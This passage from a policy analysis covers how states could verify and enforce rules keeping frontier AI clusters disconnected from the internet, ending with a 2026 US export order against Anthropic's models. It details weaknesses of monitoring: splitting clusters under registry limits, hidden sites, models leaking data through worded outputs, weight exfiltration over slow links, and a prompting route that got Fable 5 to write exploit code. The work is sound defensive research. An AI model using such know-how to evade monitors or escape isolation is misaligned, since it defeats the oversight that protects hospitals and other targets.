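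In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. This is the main evidence for the 10 MW limit, but Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may do better with unpublished methods. The detection rate also does not measure how many factories or warehouses the program would wrongly flag, and somebody would have to check each of those.

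Satellite images reveal much more about very large sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. It examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and an xAI site in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that company announcements did not always match the images. Satellites can track construction over months, but they cannot show how many chips are inside a building or what type they are.

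Infrared images can help show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, flew a thermal drone over a 50 MW building that was due to start operating in October 2025. The cooling units on the roof were cold, and SynMax concluded in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* that the building was not yet operating. A drone usually needs access to the other state's airspace, but a satellite can take pictures without that state's permission.

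Electricity records can reveal a data centre inside an ordinary-looking building, because its consumption hardly falls at night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. US officials identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with an estimated total capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A steady 10 MW load therefore justifies a closer look, but it doesn't show that the site does AI work. Lowering the threshold also adds many more candidates. By one estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. The enforcer needs the utility's cooperation to see the records, and an operator with its own generator may not appear in them.

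Someone who expects a search can hide a much larger site, for instance underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be hard to hide.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that the seabed is a less likely hiding place than underground or disguised sites on land. It considers an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw roughly 150 to 200 MW. Infrared cameras would probably miss the cluster unless the water were shallow and calm, because seawater would disperse the heat. But building it would attract attention, because only about 60 cable-laying ships exist worldwide, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables. The cluster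 would also be hard to maintain. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, which they could not easily do inside a sealed capsule.

### People who know about a site

Staff can tell an enforcer what happens inside the buildings that satellites detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six main layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. It treats satellite images only as a less robust supplement. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so a government could start one quickly. The paper calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

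The more people who know about a hidden site, the more likely it is to be reported. If each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a site known to 100 people has a 63 per cent chance of being exposed that year, and a site known to three people has a 3 per cent chance. In a state that punishes informants and their families, each person's chance may be far below 1 per cent, which is why Baker and colleagues also discuss how to protect whistleblowers from governments.

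Intelligence agencies can recruit sources inside a company, break into its computers or intercept its messages without the other state's consent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that US agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. Internet traffic reveals little about a training cluster, because the heavy traffic runs between the chips and never leaves the building. Using a covered model online does create outside traffic, but an agent's encrypted commands can look much like other business traffic. Agencies may also be unwilling to show an international body evidence that would expose a source.

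### Large clusters and single servers

An enforcer has a good chance of finding a large undeclared training cluster. The operator has to hide tens of thousands of chips drawing tens of megawatts for weeks or months, as well as the builders, suppliers and technicians involved. If an enforcer used three independent methods, each with a 50 per cent chance of finding the cluster, the chance of finding it would be 88 per cent. A government that controls the local utility, the press and the building site could lower that figure considerably.

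An operator could also divide the cluster into many small ones. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses this weakness in MIRI's own proposal for an international agreement. The proposal required states to register any cluster with more processing power than 16 H100 chips. A cheater could have kept each group of chips just below that limit and trained one model across thousands of groups over ordinary internet connections. MIRI therefore added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. According to MIRI's simulations, this nearly doubles the cost of cheating and requires five times as many groups. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI thinks some of them would disclose the operation. The simulations extrapolate from smaller experiments, so the exact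 figures are uncertain, but an operation of that size would clearly be hard to keep secret.

Even this unusually strict registry would miss a holder who only runs a finished model. An eight-chip H200 server can run a trillion-weight model, yet it falls below both limits, with half the permitted processing power and 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Ten such servers in ten offices could each run a separate copy of the model and, unlike servers training a model together, would not need to exchange data. An enforcer would probably find them only through a tip, a careless purchase or an investigation after the model had caused harm.

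A registry started now would reduce this problem only gradually. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if it recorded every new chip, the enforcer would need to search thoroughly for hidden chips only once, at the start. But that search would probably leave hundreds of thousands of chips unaccounted for, some of which will work for years. Old chips fail and fall behind newer ones, although more efficient methods also let the same chips do more. Starting the registry later would make the search harder, because companies would keep selling unregistered chips in the meantime.

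## Checking that a known site stays disconnected

Even when a site is on the enforcer's list, someone must show that the covered cluster has no route to the outside, on the day of the check and every day after.

Most research on verification addresses a related problem. Baker and colleagues asked how one state could check another's claims about what it trains and runs on thousands of AI chips. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough alone. The first uses security features built into the chips. Two more use separate devices: network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, and analogue sensors, which record physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on staff and intelligence agencies, and also help to find hidden sites. Baker and colleagues expect operators could get round the chip and device layers until engineers make substantial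 progress on them.

The layers were designed for rules about models, data and code, and largely exclude companies' general cybersecurity. An isolation rule is a cybersecurity rule, so only part of the scheme applies to it. Cameras and checks of building plans, which are only supplements in the original scheme, become more important.

| Method | What it measures | Whom the enforcer must trust | Readiness |
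|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting cables and building plans | Physical links present on the day | Its own inspectors, and the operator to open every room | Usable now |
| Cameras and seals | Whether anyone disturbed the equipment between visits | The makers of the devices and the people who review the footage | Usable now |
| Network taps | Traffic on the tapped cables | The tap's designer and manufacturer | On sale for outside links; mostly undeveloped for links between chips |
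| Recording gateway | A fingerprint of the data crossing the cluster's boundary | No single processor, but whoever guarantees that there is no other way out | A design and a software simulation |
| Bandwidth limit | How much data can cross in a given time | The maker of the limiting equipment and those who guard it | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Attestation | Which software a chip is running | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Basic versions exist, but probably not secure against a state |
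| Staff interviews | What employees have seen | The employees, and any government that could punish them | Usable now; reliability unclear |

### Visits, plans and seals

Inspections could begin immediately, and Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects a violation.

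The best time to start looking for hidden connections is during construction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, visits plants while they are being built to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres to rule out hidden rooms with undeclared clusters. Inspectors could look for undeclared cable ducts on the same visit. In a finished building, they would have to open floors and ceilings.

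Even a thorough visit shows only whether a site is disconnected that day. Suppose an operator connects its cluster to the internet for three consecutive days in a year, and inspectors arrive unannounced on twelve random days. Each visit has a 3 in 365 chance of falling within the breach, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 3/365)^12, or about 9 per cent. An even chance of catching the breach would take 84 random visits a year, and a 95 per cent chance would take 363. Inspectors who came every third day would catch any three-day breach with only 122 visits, but the operator would soon learn the timetable and could connect for the two days between visits.

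Inspectors can detect a breach much more easily if it leaves traces they can find later. They can put a numbered seal over each unused network socket and on each cabinet door, so that anyone who uses the socket or opens the door has to break the seal. Cameras can record the places where cables enter. Data centres already have security cameras, and the IAEA uses tamper-evident ones, which show visible signs of interference. An inspector can review the footage at the site, so the cameras need no outside connection.

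Seals and cameras allow a monthly visit to cover the whole month before it. The chance of detecting a breach then depends on whether it disturbed anything, rather than on whether a visit happened to coincide with it. But the enforcer would still learn of a breach about two weeks late on average. Cameras also cannot show a change of settings on equipment that has a permitted link, and an hour-long gap in the footage could be an innocent failure. For such doubtful evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for an explanation to a focused investigation, and then to a temporary pause of the cluster.

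Some proposals go further than disconnection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to power down AI hardware that the authority could not adequately verify, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. This is easier to check than disconnection because a cluster without power cannot run a model, whatever its network connections. But a shutdown would also hurt honest operators whose buildings are simply hard to inspect, so an enforcer would probably use it only as a last resort.

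### Recording what crosses the boundary

A site with a few approved links needs a check on what passes through them, which a network tap can provide. Taps for outside links are ordinary commercial products, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of them to record trades. The check is simple on a cable that is supposed to carry nothing, because any signal is a violation.

Taps inside the cluster are much harder to build than taps at its boundary. According to Baker and colleagues, links between individual chips carry data on the order of a terabyte per second, so a tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in about a second and could keep only samples. Its designers would also have to modify some of the most advanced and secretive parts of the hardware. The enforcer also could not read encrypted traffic unless the operator shared the keys. An enforcer who only wants to know about outside connections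 can avoid most of these problems by tapping the boundary.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for this purpose. All traffic entering or leaving the cluster would pass through it. The gateway first overwrites the adjustable parts of each data packet's header, where someone could hide a message. The operator and the enforcer generate the replacement values jointly, so that neither controls them. The gateway then releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.

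The gateway also computes a hash of the contents, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes and can't be reversed to recover the data. The enforcer receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the full records. Later the enforcer picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which reruns the declared model to check whether it gives the same output. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light so that both sides receive a copy, let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

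Random checks are effective against sustained cheating but almost useless against a single bad message. If an operator has falsified one record in every thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. If one record in a billion is false, the same number of checks has about a 0.0003 per cent chance of finding it. An enforcer worried about one successful attack on a hospital would have to check every record.

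Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's records for a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would fill 1,260 petabytes of disks costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that the operator sends every token in a separate package with some 200 bytes of formatting. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

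Nobody has yet tested the complete device in hardware. A software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the traffic in the storage example. Speed may not be the main obstacle, because other researchers have built equipment that cleans packets in a similar way at 100 gigabits a second.

The model's own answers are a more serious weakness, because a language model can hide information in how it words a reply. Running the model again exposes most of this, but small differences between runs mean that some could go undetected. Cankaya and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, a fully occupied cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes a model's outputs exactly reproducible could prevent most of this leakage, and some developers already use it.

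The gateway also does not limit the hidden messages that can enter, and it records traffic without checking whether the traffic is harmful. Its designers assume that physical monitoring has already ruled out every other connection. The gateway is therefore a way to monitor a permitted link, and inspectors would still have to establish that the cluster has no other links.

### Slowing the link

An enforcer can also limit how fast data crosses the boundary. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits promising for a different purpose, stopping separate groups of chips from training a model together. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to everything else. The slow link can carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training.

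The same limit would delay the theft of a model. Sending a one-terabyte weights file (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second. At 10 megabits a second it takes 9.3 days, long enough for an inspector or an automatic alarm to notice the unusual flow. A thief could make the transfer look more like normal traffic by using only a tenth of the slower link, but it would then take about three months.

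The limit cannot be much tighter than this if the cluster serves customers. At the speed assumed for the gateway, 128 chips produce 256,000 tokens a second, or about 8 megabits a second at four bytes of text per token. A link just fast enough for this traffic could carry the weights out in 11 or 12 days if nobody examined the contents. A training cluster has less to send, so its limit can be much tighter. Under a limit of one gigabyte a day, the same theft would take 1,000 days.

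Bandwidth limits barely protect computers outside the site. A 10-kilobyte attack program, about the size of a few pages of text, crosses a 10-megabit-per-second link in less than a hundredth of a second. Even at 1 kilobit per second, it takes only 80 seconds. Relying on slow links would make the model's weights harder to steal, but the model could still send commands to other people's machines.

### Signed statements from the chips

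Attestation can describe a chip's software as well as help locate the chip. A feature called secure boot prevents a chip from starting unless its basic software is an approved version. That software can keep signed records of which model ran on which data. Existing chips can do some of this, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot project with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

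These records could show whether the covered model is on the cluster under inspection, which inspecting the cables cannot. They are much less informative about isolation, because a chip can correctly report that it is running approved software while another machine in the same rack is connected to the internet.

The enforcer also has to trust the chip. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Manufacturers can repair some flaws with a software update, but usually can't fix flaws in the hardware this way. Replacing four million flawed H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

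*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that count their own operations in a way an enforcer could rely on, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. If work had started in mid-2026, such chips would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

An air gap complicates software checks as well as location checks. One way to ensure that an operator doesn't swap the software between checks is to send the chip a question at an unpredictable moment and require a signed answer within a very short time, but Baker and colleagues note that this may be incompatible with an air gap. Instead, each chip could keep a protected count of the records it has signed. During a visit, an inspector would read the count and ask to see every record, which would reveal whether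 the operator had withheld any.

### What the staff know

Employees can describe parts of a site that inspectors overlook. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, partly because interviewees may lie convincingly.

Interviews with staff are better suited to checking isolation than most other subjects. Staff are likely to be good witnesses to whether colleagues follow security practices that affect their daily work, as a ban on remote login does. Hundreds of people usually work on a frontier model. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to the first Gemini models. If they were all logging in from home to a cluster that the company had declared offline, the company would find it very difficult to keep all of them quiet.

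Interviews would probably miss a short breach, which might involve only one technician and one cable. Honest staff can also be wrong, as they were in 2026 at companies that believed their test systems were isolated. Interviewers would therefore do better to ask engineers what they have seen than managers whether the site is compliant. As AI models take over more of the engineering, fewer people may know anything useful, although somebody will still have to maintain the building.

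### Why compute monitoring cannot show a connection

Much of the research on verification focuses on measuring how much processing a cluster does. In the usual method, the operator declares its jobs, and the enforcer uses power meters or other sensors to estimate the total work the chips did. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of that work, there was no time left for a large secret job.

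The measurements are still crude. Ansari cites programs that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested these programs against an operator who tries to disguise the training. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study gives the rate of false alarms.

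Even perfect measurements would not establish whether an isolation rule covers a model or where the model's output goes. Two models of the same size and design need the same number of operations for each token, so a covered model and a harmless one can look alike on a power meter. Writing a command also takes the same arithmetic whether the command goes to a sealed test machine or to a hospital's server. Sending it takes so little extra processing that no sensor on the AI chips would register it.

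Small measurement errors can also hide dangerous work. If the enforcer can measure the activity of a 10,000-chip cluster only to within 5 per cent, the activity of 500 chips could go undetected. Those chips could fill 62 eight-chip servers, each able to run a trillion-weight model. Baker and colleagues accept that small deployments could be missed in this way, since they aimed to verify large ones.

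Rerunning part of the work gives better evidence of which model ran. The enforcer picks random pieces of the declared work, and chips that both sides trust rerun them to check whether the declared model produces the declared output. But this can only confirm what the operator declared, and it cannot show where else the output went.

### Monitoring without a connection

Several of these methods work best with a live feed, which would let an enforcer in another city watch the cameras, query the chips and see at once if traffic rose. A strict isolation rule forbids the cable this requires. If the rule makes an exception for monitoring, the model might escape through the monitoring system. The danger is realistic, since OpenAI's testers found weaknesses in almost all the services that OpenAI had left connected. The enforcer has to choose between inspectors on site, delayed records and a supervised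 link.

Resident inspectors need no link to the cluster and could unplug a cable themselves if the law allowed it. But keeping one inspector on duty at all times takes about five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,750 of them. One inspector also cannot watch every hall. Even this minimal cover would take about 1,700 to 6,600 people across the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. The initial number could be far lower, because only a small share of these sites would hold covered models at first.

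The second option is to let cameras, taps and chips store their records at the site until an inspector collects them. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping many monitoring devices off the internet for the operator's sake as well, so that it need not fear that they will leak its secrets or let an outsider sabotage the cluster. But if inspectors collect the records once a week, they will get evidence of a breach three and a half days late on average, and will still have to analyse it. At 1 gigabit a second, the weights would have left the site in 2.2 hours. Delayed records can support a penalty and may deter an operator who expects one, but they will not stop a model that is already attacking something.

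A supervised link is the fastest option, and the enforcer can make it much safer by restricting it to one-way traffic at a very low data rate. At 1 kilobit a second, a one-terabyte file would take about 250 years to leave. The same link could carry nearly four hashes a second, or a regular signal that all seals were intact. If the signal stopped, inspectors would go to the site. The receiving computer should accept only a fixed set of messages, because a short piece of attack code could still get out. Because the link is one-way, the enforcer would have to leave its own equipment inside the site to send queries to the chips.

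Stored records combined with a slow outward alarm look like a reasonable compromise for a training cluster. The isolation rule would have to permit the alarm explicitly, or an operator who installed one would be breaking it. The recording gateway is closer to what an enforcer would need for a model that serves customers online.

### How soon the technical methods could be ready

The most optimistic forecast comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published in July 2025. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could within a few years with serious effort. Their summary table marks this as "No" at the time of writing and "Yes" after five years of such effort.

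They reached this conclusion on the pessimistic assumptions that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that methods would improve rapidly, that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover even those uses. They describe two technical routes. One relies on security features already in leading chips, and the other on network equipment that hashes all traffic, as the 2026 gateway would. Both need a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where programs could check an operator's data and report only whether the operator complied.

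This forecast is about rules on computation, so it supports an isolation rule only indirectly. Part of an isolation rule is easier to check, because inspectors can trace cables with existing tools. The technical part might also need less equipment. Fine-grained monitoring of what chips compute could require a device for every chip, or millions of devices in total, whereas a check on outside connections needs devices only at the boundary of each cluster. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy equipment separate from the chips with as little as several months of focused work.

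That work had hardly begun when Baker and colleagues wrote. They counted $4.1 million in research grants in 2024 for one leading family of monitoring devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a broader group. Even the higher total is less than the estimated cost of a year's disks for one large site with a gateway. The gateway was still a design in June 2026, almost a year into the forecast period. The forecast date depends on serious effort, so it gets later for as long as that effort has not started.

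Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known sites. They expect a combination of inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, chip features and repeated workloads to be enough. They consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. No full-scale trial supports this expectation yet, and they considered only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

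### Trade secrets, military sites and shared buildings

Inspectors need less confidential information to check an isolation rule than to check most AI rules. They have to see where the cables go, but they don't need to know what the weights contain or how the company trained them. Companies will still object that inspectors could steal their designs, since a model's weights may be worth billions of dollars and the layout of a cluster is also valuable. To reduce this risk, the operator's staff can accompany inspectors everywhere, as host countries do in nuclear arms control, and the parties can agree in advance what an interviewer may ask.

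Monitoring devices are a harder case, because an enforcer's tap could contain a hidden spying function. Baker and colleagues propose using simple, published designs that both sides examine, physically scanning the devices, and completely dismantling some chosen at random. These checks would take time but look workable for a few devices at the boundary. Hashes could also reveal information if each covered only a few words, because the enforcer could hash likely phrases until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues reply that covering more text with each hash makes such guessing impractical.

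The same objection is stronger for military sites. A state that opens a building to prove its compliance may reveal things that weaken its defence, and this risk could make it refuse the agreement altogether. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI clusters next to sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. They also suggest that states could negotiate the delay between an activity and its verification. For the most secretive users, they propose research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could examine before the owner moved them to an undisclosed location.

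Separate buildings are sensible for new clusters but do not help with clusters already inside military bases. The containers are poorly suited to an isolation rule because, once one has left for a secret location, its own monitoring equipment has to show that nobody has plugged in a cable, and that equipment may have no permitted way to report. Armed forces have their own reasons to keep such systems offline, so many military clusters may well comply, but other states would have to take much of that on trust. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI in weapons even after five years of serious effort.

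In a shared commercial data centre, a covered cluster may be one floor below the servers that host a bank's website. The building cannot go offline, and a tap on its main cable would copy every customer's traffic. The enforcer would therefore have to draw the boundary around the covered cluster alone, which would need its own locked room and cables and no connection to the building's common network. The operator's remote management system needs particular attention because it may reach every machine in the building, including those in the locked room.

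The draft treaty avoids much of this difficulty by concentrating AI chips in monitored facilities. This would make inspection easier but force many customers to move. It would not settle who is to blame when a cloud company owns the building and a developer runs the model. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the cloud company to report violations by its customers. The enforcer could treat the company as complicit if it failed to report a violation it could reasonably have noticed. This test is fair for an open cable, because the cloud company controls the building's network and can find the connection more easily than anyone else.

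## Data-centre location and the limits of each state's authority

The owner of a data centre and the developer that runs a model in it may be subject to different governments. Each government has full control only inside its own borders, so an enforcer that finds a connected model abroad usually has to either persuade another government to disconnect the model or put pressure on a company the enforcer can punish.

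### Five grounds for acting

Lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A state may make rules about some events abroad, such as crimes that its citizens commit there. But in the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A state can have any of five links to a connected model, and what it may do depends on which links it has.

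A state has the most power over data centres on its own territory. Its officials can enter the building, search it, seize equipment and cut the cables if its law authorises them to. A state can also give up this power. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of government databases on servers in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian consent. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 would let foreign law govern some data centres on Saudi soil. An enforcer should therefore check that the host government can enter a particular site.

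A state can order companies incorporated in its territory to act anywhere in the world. It can search their headquarters, fine them and prosecute their directors. It cannot send inspectors into their buildings abroad, but it may not need to, because an administrator at headquarters can often shut down a distant server. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 uses this kind of authority to require American providers to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. The authority is harder to use over a foreign subsidiary, which is a separate company under its host country's law and may receive conflicting orders from two governments.

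A state whose companies make essential technology can require a licence to export it and attach conditions. If a buyer breaks the conditions, the state can block further supplies of chips, spare parts and updates, but it cannot enter the buyer's building. An American rule from January 2025 extended this authority to the weights of advanced closed models trained anywhere in the world, if the training site was built around American AI chips. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule that May. According to the National Law Review, the text was still in the regulations in July 2026, and the department could revive it without notice.

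A state where the developer sells its service can set conditions of sale, impose fines, collect them from local bank accounts and ban the service. These powers give it influence over a data centre abroad only if the developer would rather comply than leave the market, so states with large markets have much more influence than states with small ones.

A state that suffers harm can investigate its own damaged systems, charge the people responsible and freeze any assets they hold in its territory, but it may never be able to arrest them. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. After the Medicare breach, Australian officials could take their own portal offline but had no power over the computers that had run OpenAI's agent.

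A state can send its own officials to disconnect a data centre only if the data centre is on its territory. It can order a company incorporated under its law to do the disconnecting. The other three links mostly let the state penalise a company that refuses.

### A case involving four states

Suppose a developer from state A rents chips owned by a firm from state B and housed in a data centre in state C. The developer's model gets online and damages computers at a hospital in state D. All four states have an isolation rule, but they have no agreement to help one another.

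| State | Link to the case | What it can compel alone | Where it needs cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer's home | The developer must stop the model, hand over its records and pay any fine | Inspecting the cluster in C; obtaining the chip owner's own records |
| B | The chip owner's home | The chip owner must suspend the developer's account and hand over its customer records | Inspecting the cluster in C; learning from the developer which model was running |
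| C | The data centre's location | The site must open its doors, disconnect the cluster and give up equipment | Finding out which machines ran the model, and whether other copies exist |
| D | The hospital's location | The hospital must preserve evidence, and local internet providers must block the attacking addresses | Identifying the developer, stopping the model at its source and arresting anyone abroad |

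The four states also hold different information. D learns of the damage first, but may have only an internet address that leads to the data centre in C. Officials in C can disconnect the model, but the building may hold thousands of servers used by many customers. Without the chip owner's records, they may have to choose between a slow search and cutting off every customer. The chip owner knows who rents each server, but perhaps not what the customer is running on it. The developer knows which model was involved and where its other authorised copies are.

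The fastest solution might be for D to telephone the chip owner, who can suspend a customer's account within minutes if the contract allows it. Getting the customer's data is harder, because B's law may forbid the owner to give it directly to a foreign government. Formal requests for evidence are slow. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer one. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention gives its members round-the-clock contact points and a quick way to ask each other to preserve data, which helps a later prosecution but does not stop an attack.

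If C had no isolation rule, its officials might have no legal grounds to enter the building until the model caused harm that was a crime under C's law. A and B could still give orders to their own companies. If A had no rule, C could disconnect the cluster, but the developer could copy the weights to rented chips in a fifth state, and the other governments would have to start enforcement again. A's participation is especially valuable because its orders still bind the developer after the model moves.

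A loses its advantage if a thief is running the model, because A may have nobody to give orders to, while C can still disconnect the machines. If the developer is an agency of A's government, state immunity will generally protect it from D's courts, and D can do little beyond diplomacy and sanctions.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

The world's AI chips are concentrated in the United States and China. In May 2025, Epoch AI put about 75 per cent of the capacity of known AI clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though its data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total. According to the National Law Review, the two countries controlled roughly 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI development in July 2026. That figure matches the sum of Epoch's and may come from them, so it is not necessarily independent confirmation.

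A country's share of the world's AI compute can depend on whether compute is counted by location or by owner. Epoch's estimate of chip smuggling implies that China had about 9 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised in AI. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 per cent of the sites that other organisations used for AI work. The owner of a rented AI cluster in a third country is therefore likely to be subject to the authority of the American or Chinese government.

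American developers have also announced large sites abroad. In May 2025, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due to open in 2026. The Emirati company G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. In November 2025, xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a company backed by the Saudi state. These figures are all for planned capacity.

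If a model in the Abu Dhabi cluster attacked a Dutch hospital, the United States would have authority over OpenAI, Oracle and the export licences for the chips, but only the Emirates could send an inspector into the building without another government's permission. An American isolation rule would cover this cluster if it applied to American companies wherever they operate, but not if it applied only to buildings in the United States.

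The remaining tenth of the world's compute is outside the United States and China. If the same share applied to the 20.2 million AI chips Epoch has counted, about two million chips would be outside the two countries, enough for 250,000 servers that could each run a trillion-weight model. An agreement between the two countries could therefore cover nearly all frontier training and still leave many places to run a copied model.

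### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US government order to Anthropic in June 2026 is the clearest evidence of what a state can do through a developer. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

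A US government order reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted that the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

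The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department often uses such letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but it had never issued one this broad. Mondaq, a legal news site, called the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

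The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited one power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another over exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The Commerce Department had also said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely did not count as an export. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that export rules deal with the transfer of an identifiable item, whereas anyone can call an online model at any time.

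Four members of Congress questioned the Commerce Department's authority in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), and Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic negotiated rather than challenge the order in court.

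On 26 June, the government exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes the letter withdrawing the order, which says that neither model needs an export licence any longer. Mythos 5 nevertheless remained limited to approved American organisations under Anthropic's agreement with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, according to DW, which cited Reuters. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic also agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

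Authority over a developer can therefore take effect quickly. Ninety minutes is less time than a thief would need to copy a one-terabyte model at one gigabit a second. The order worked because Anthropic is an American company and obeyed it. It also cut off users worldwide, and no American official had to enter a foreign data centre or ask a foreign government for help.

An isolation order would have to do more than this order, which blocked foreign users but did not require Anthropic to disconnect any computer from the internet. Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have kept using both models on connected machines. The government also did not need to go inside a data centre to check the result, since any customer could see that the service had stopped, but nobody outside a company can see whether an internal test cluster is still connected.

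The order also had no effect on other developers' models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Moonshot would have much less reason to obey a similar order from the US government, which also cannot switch off the Chinese open-weight models that people run on their own servers.

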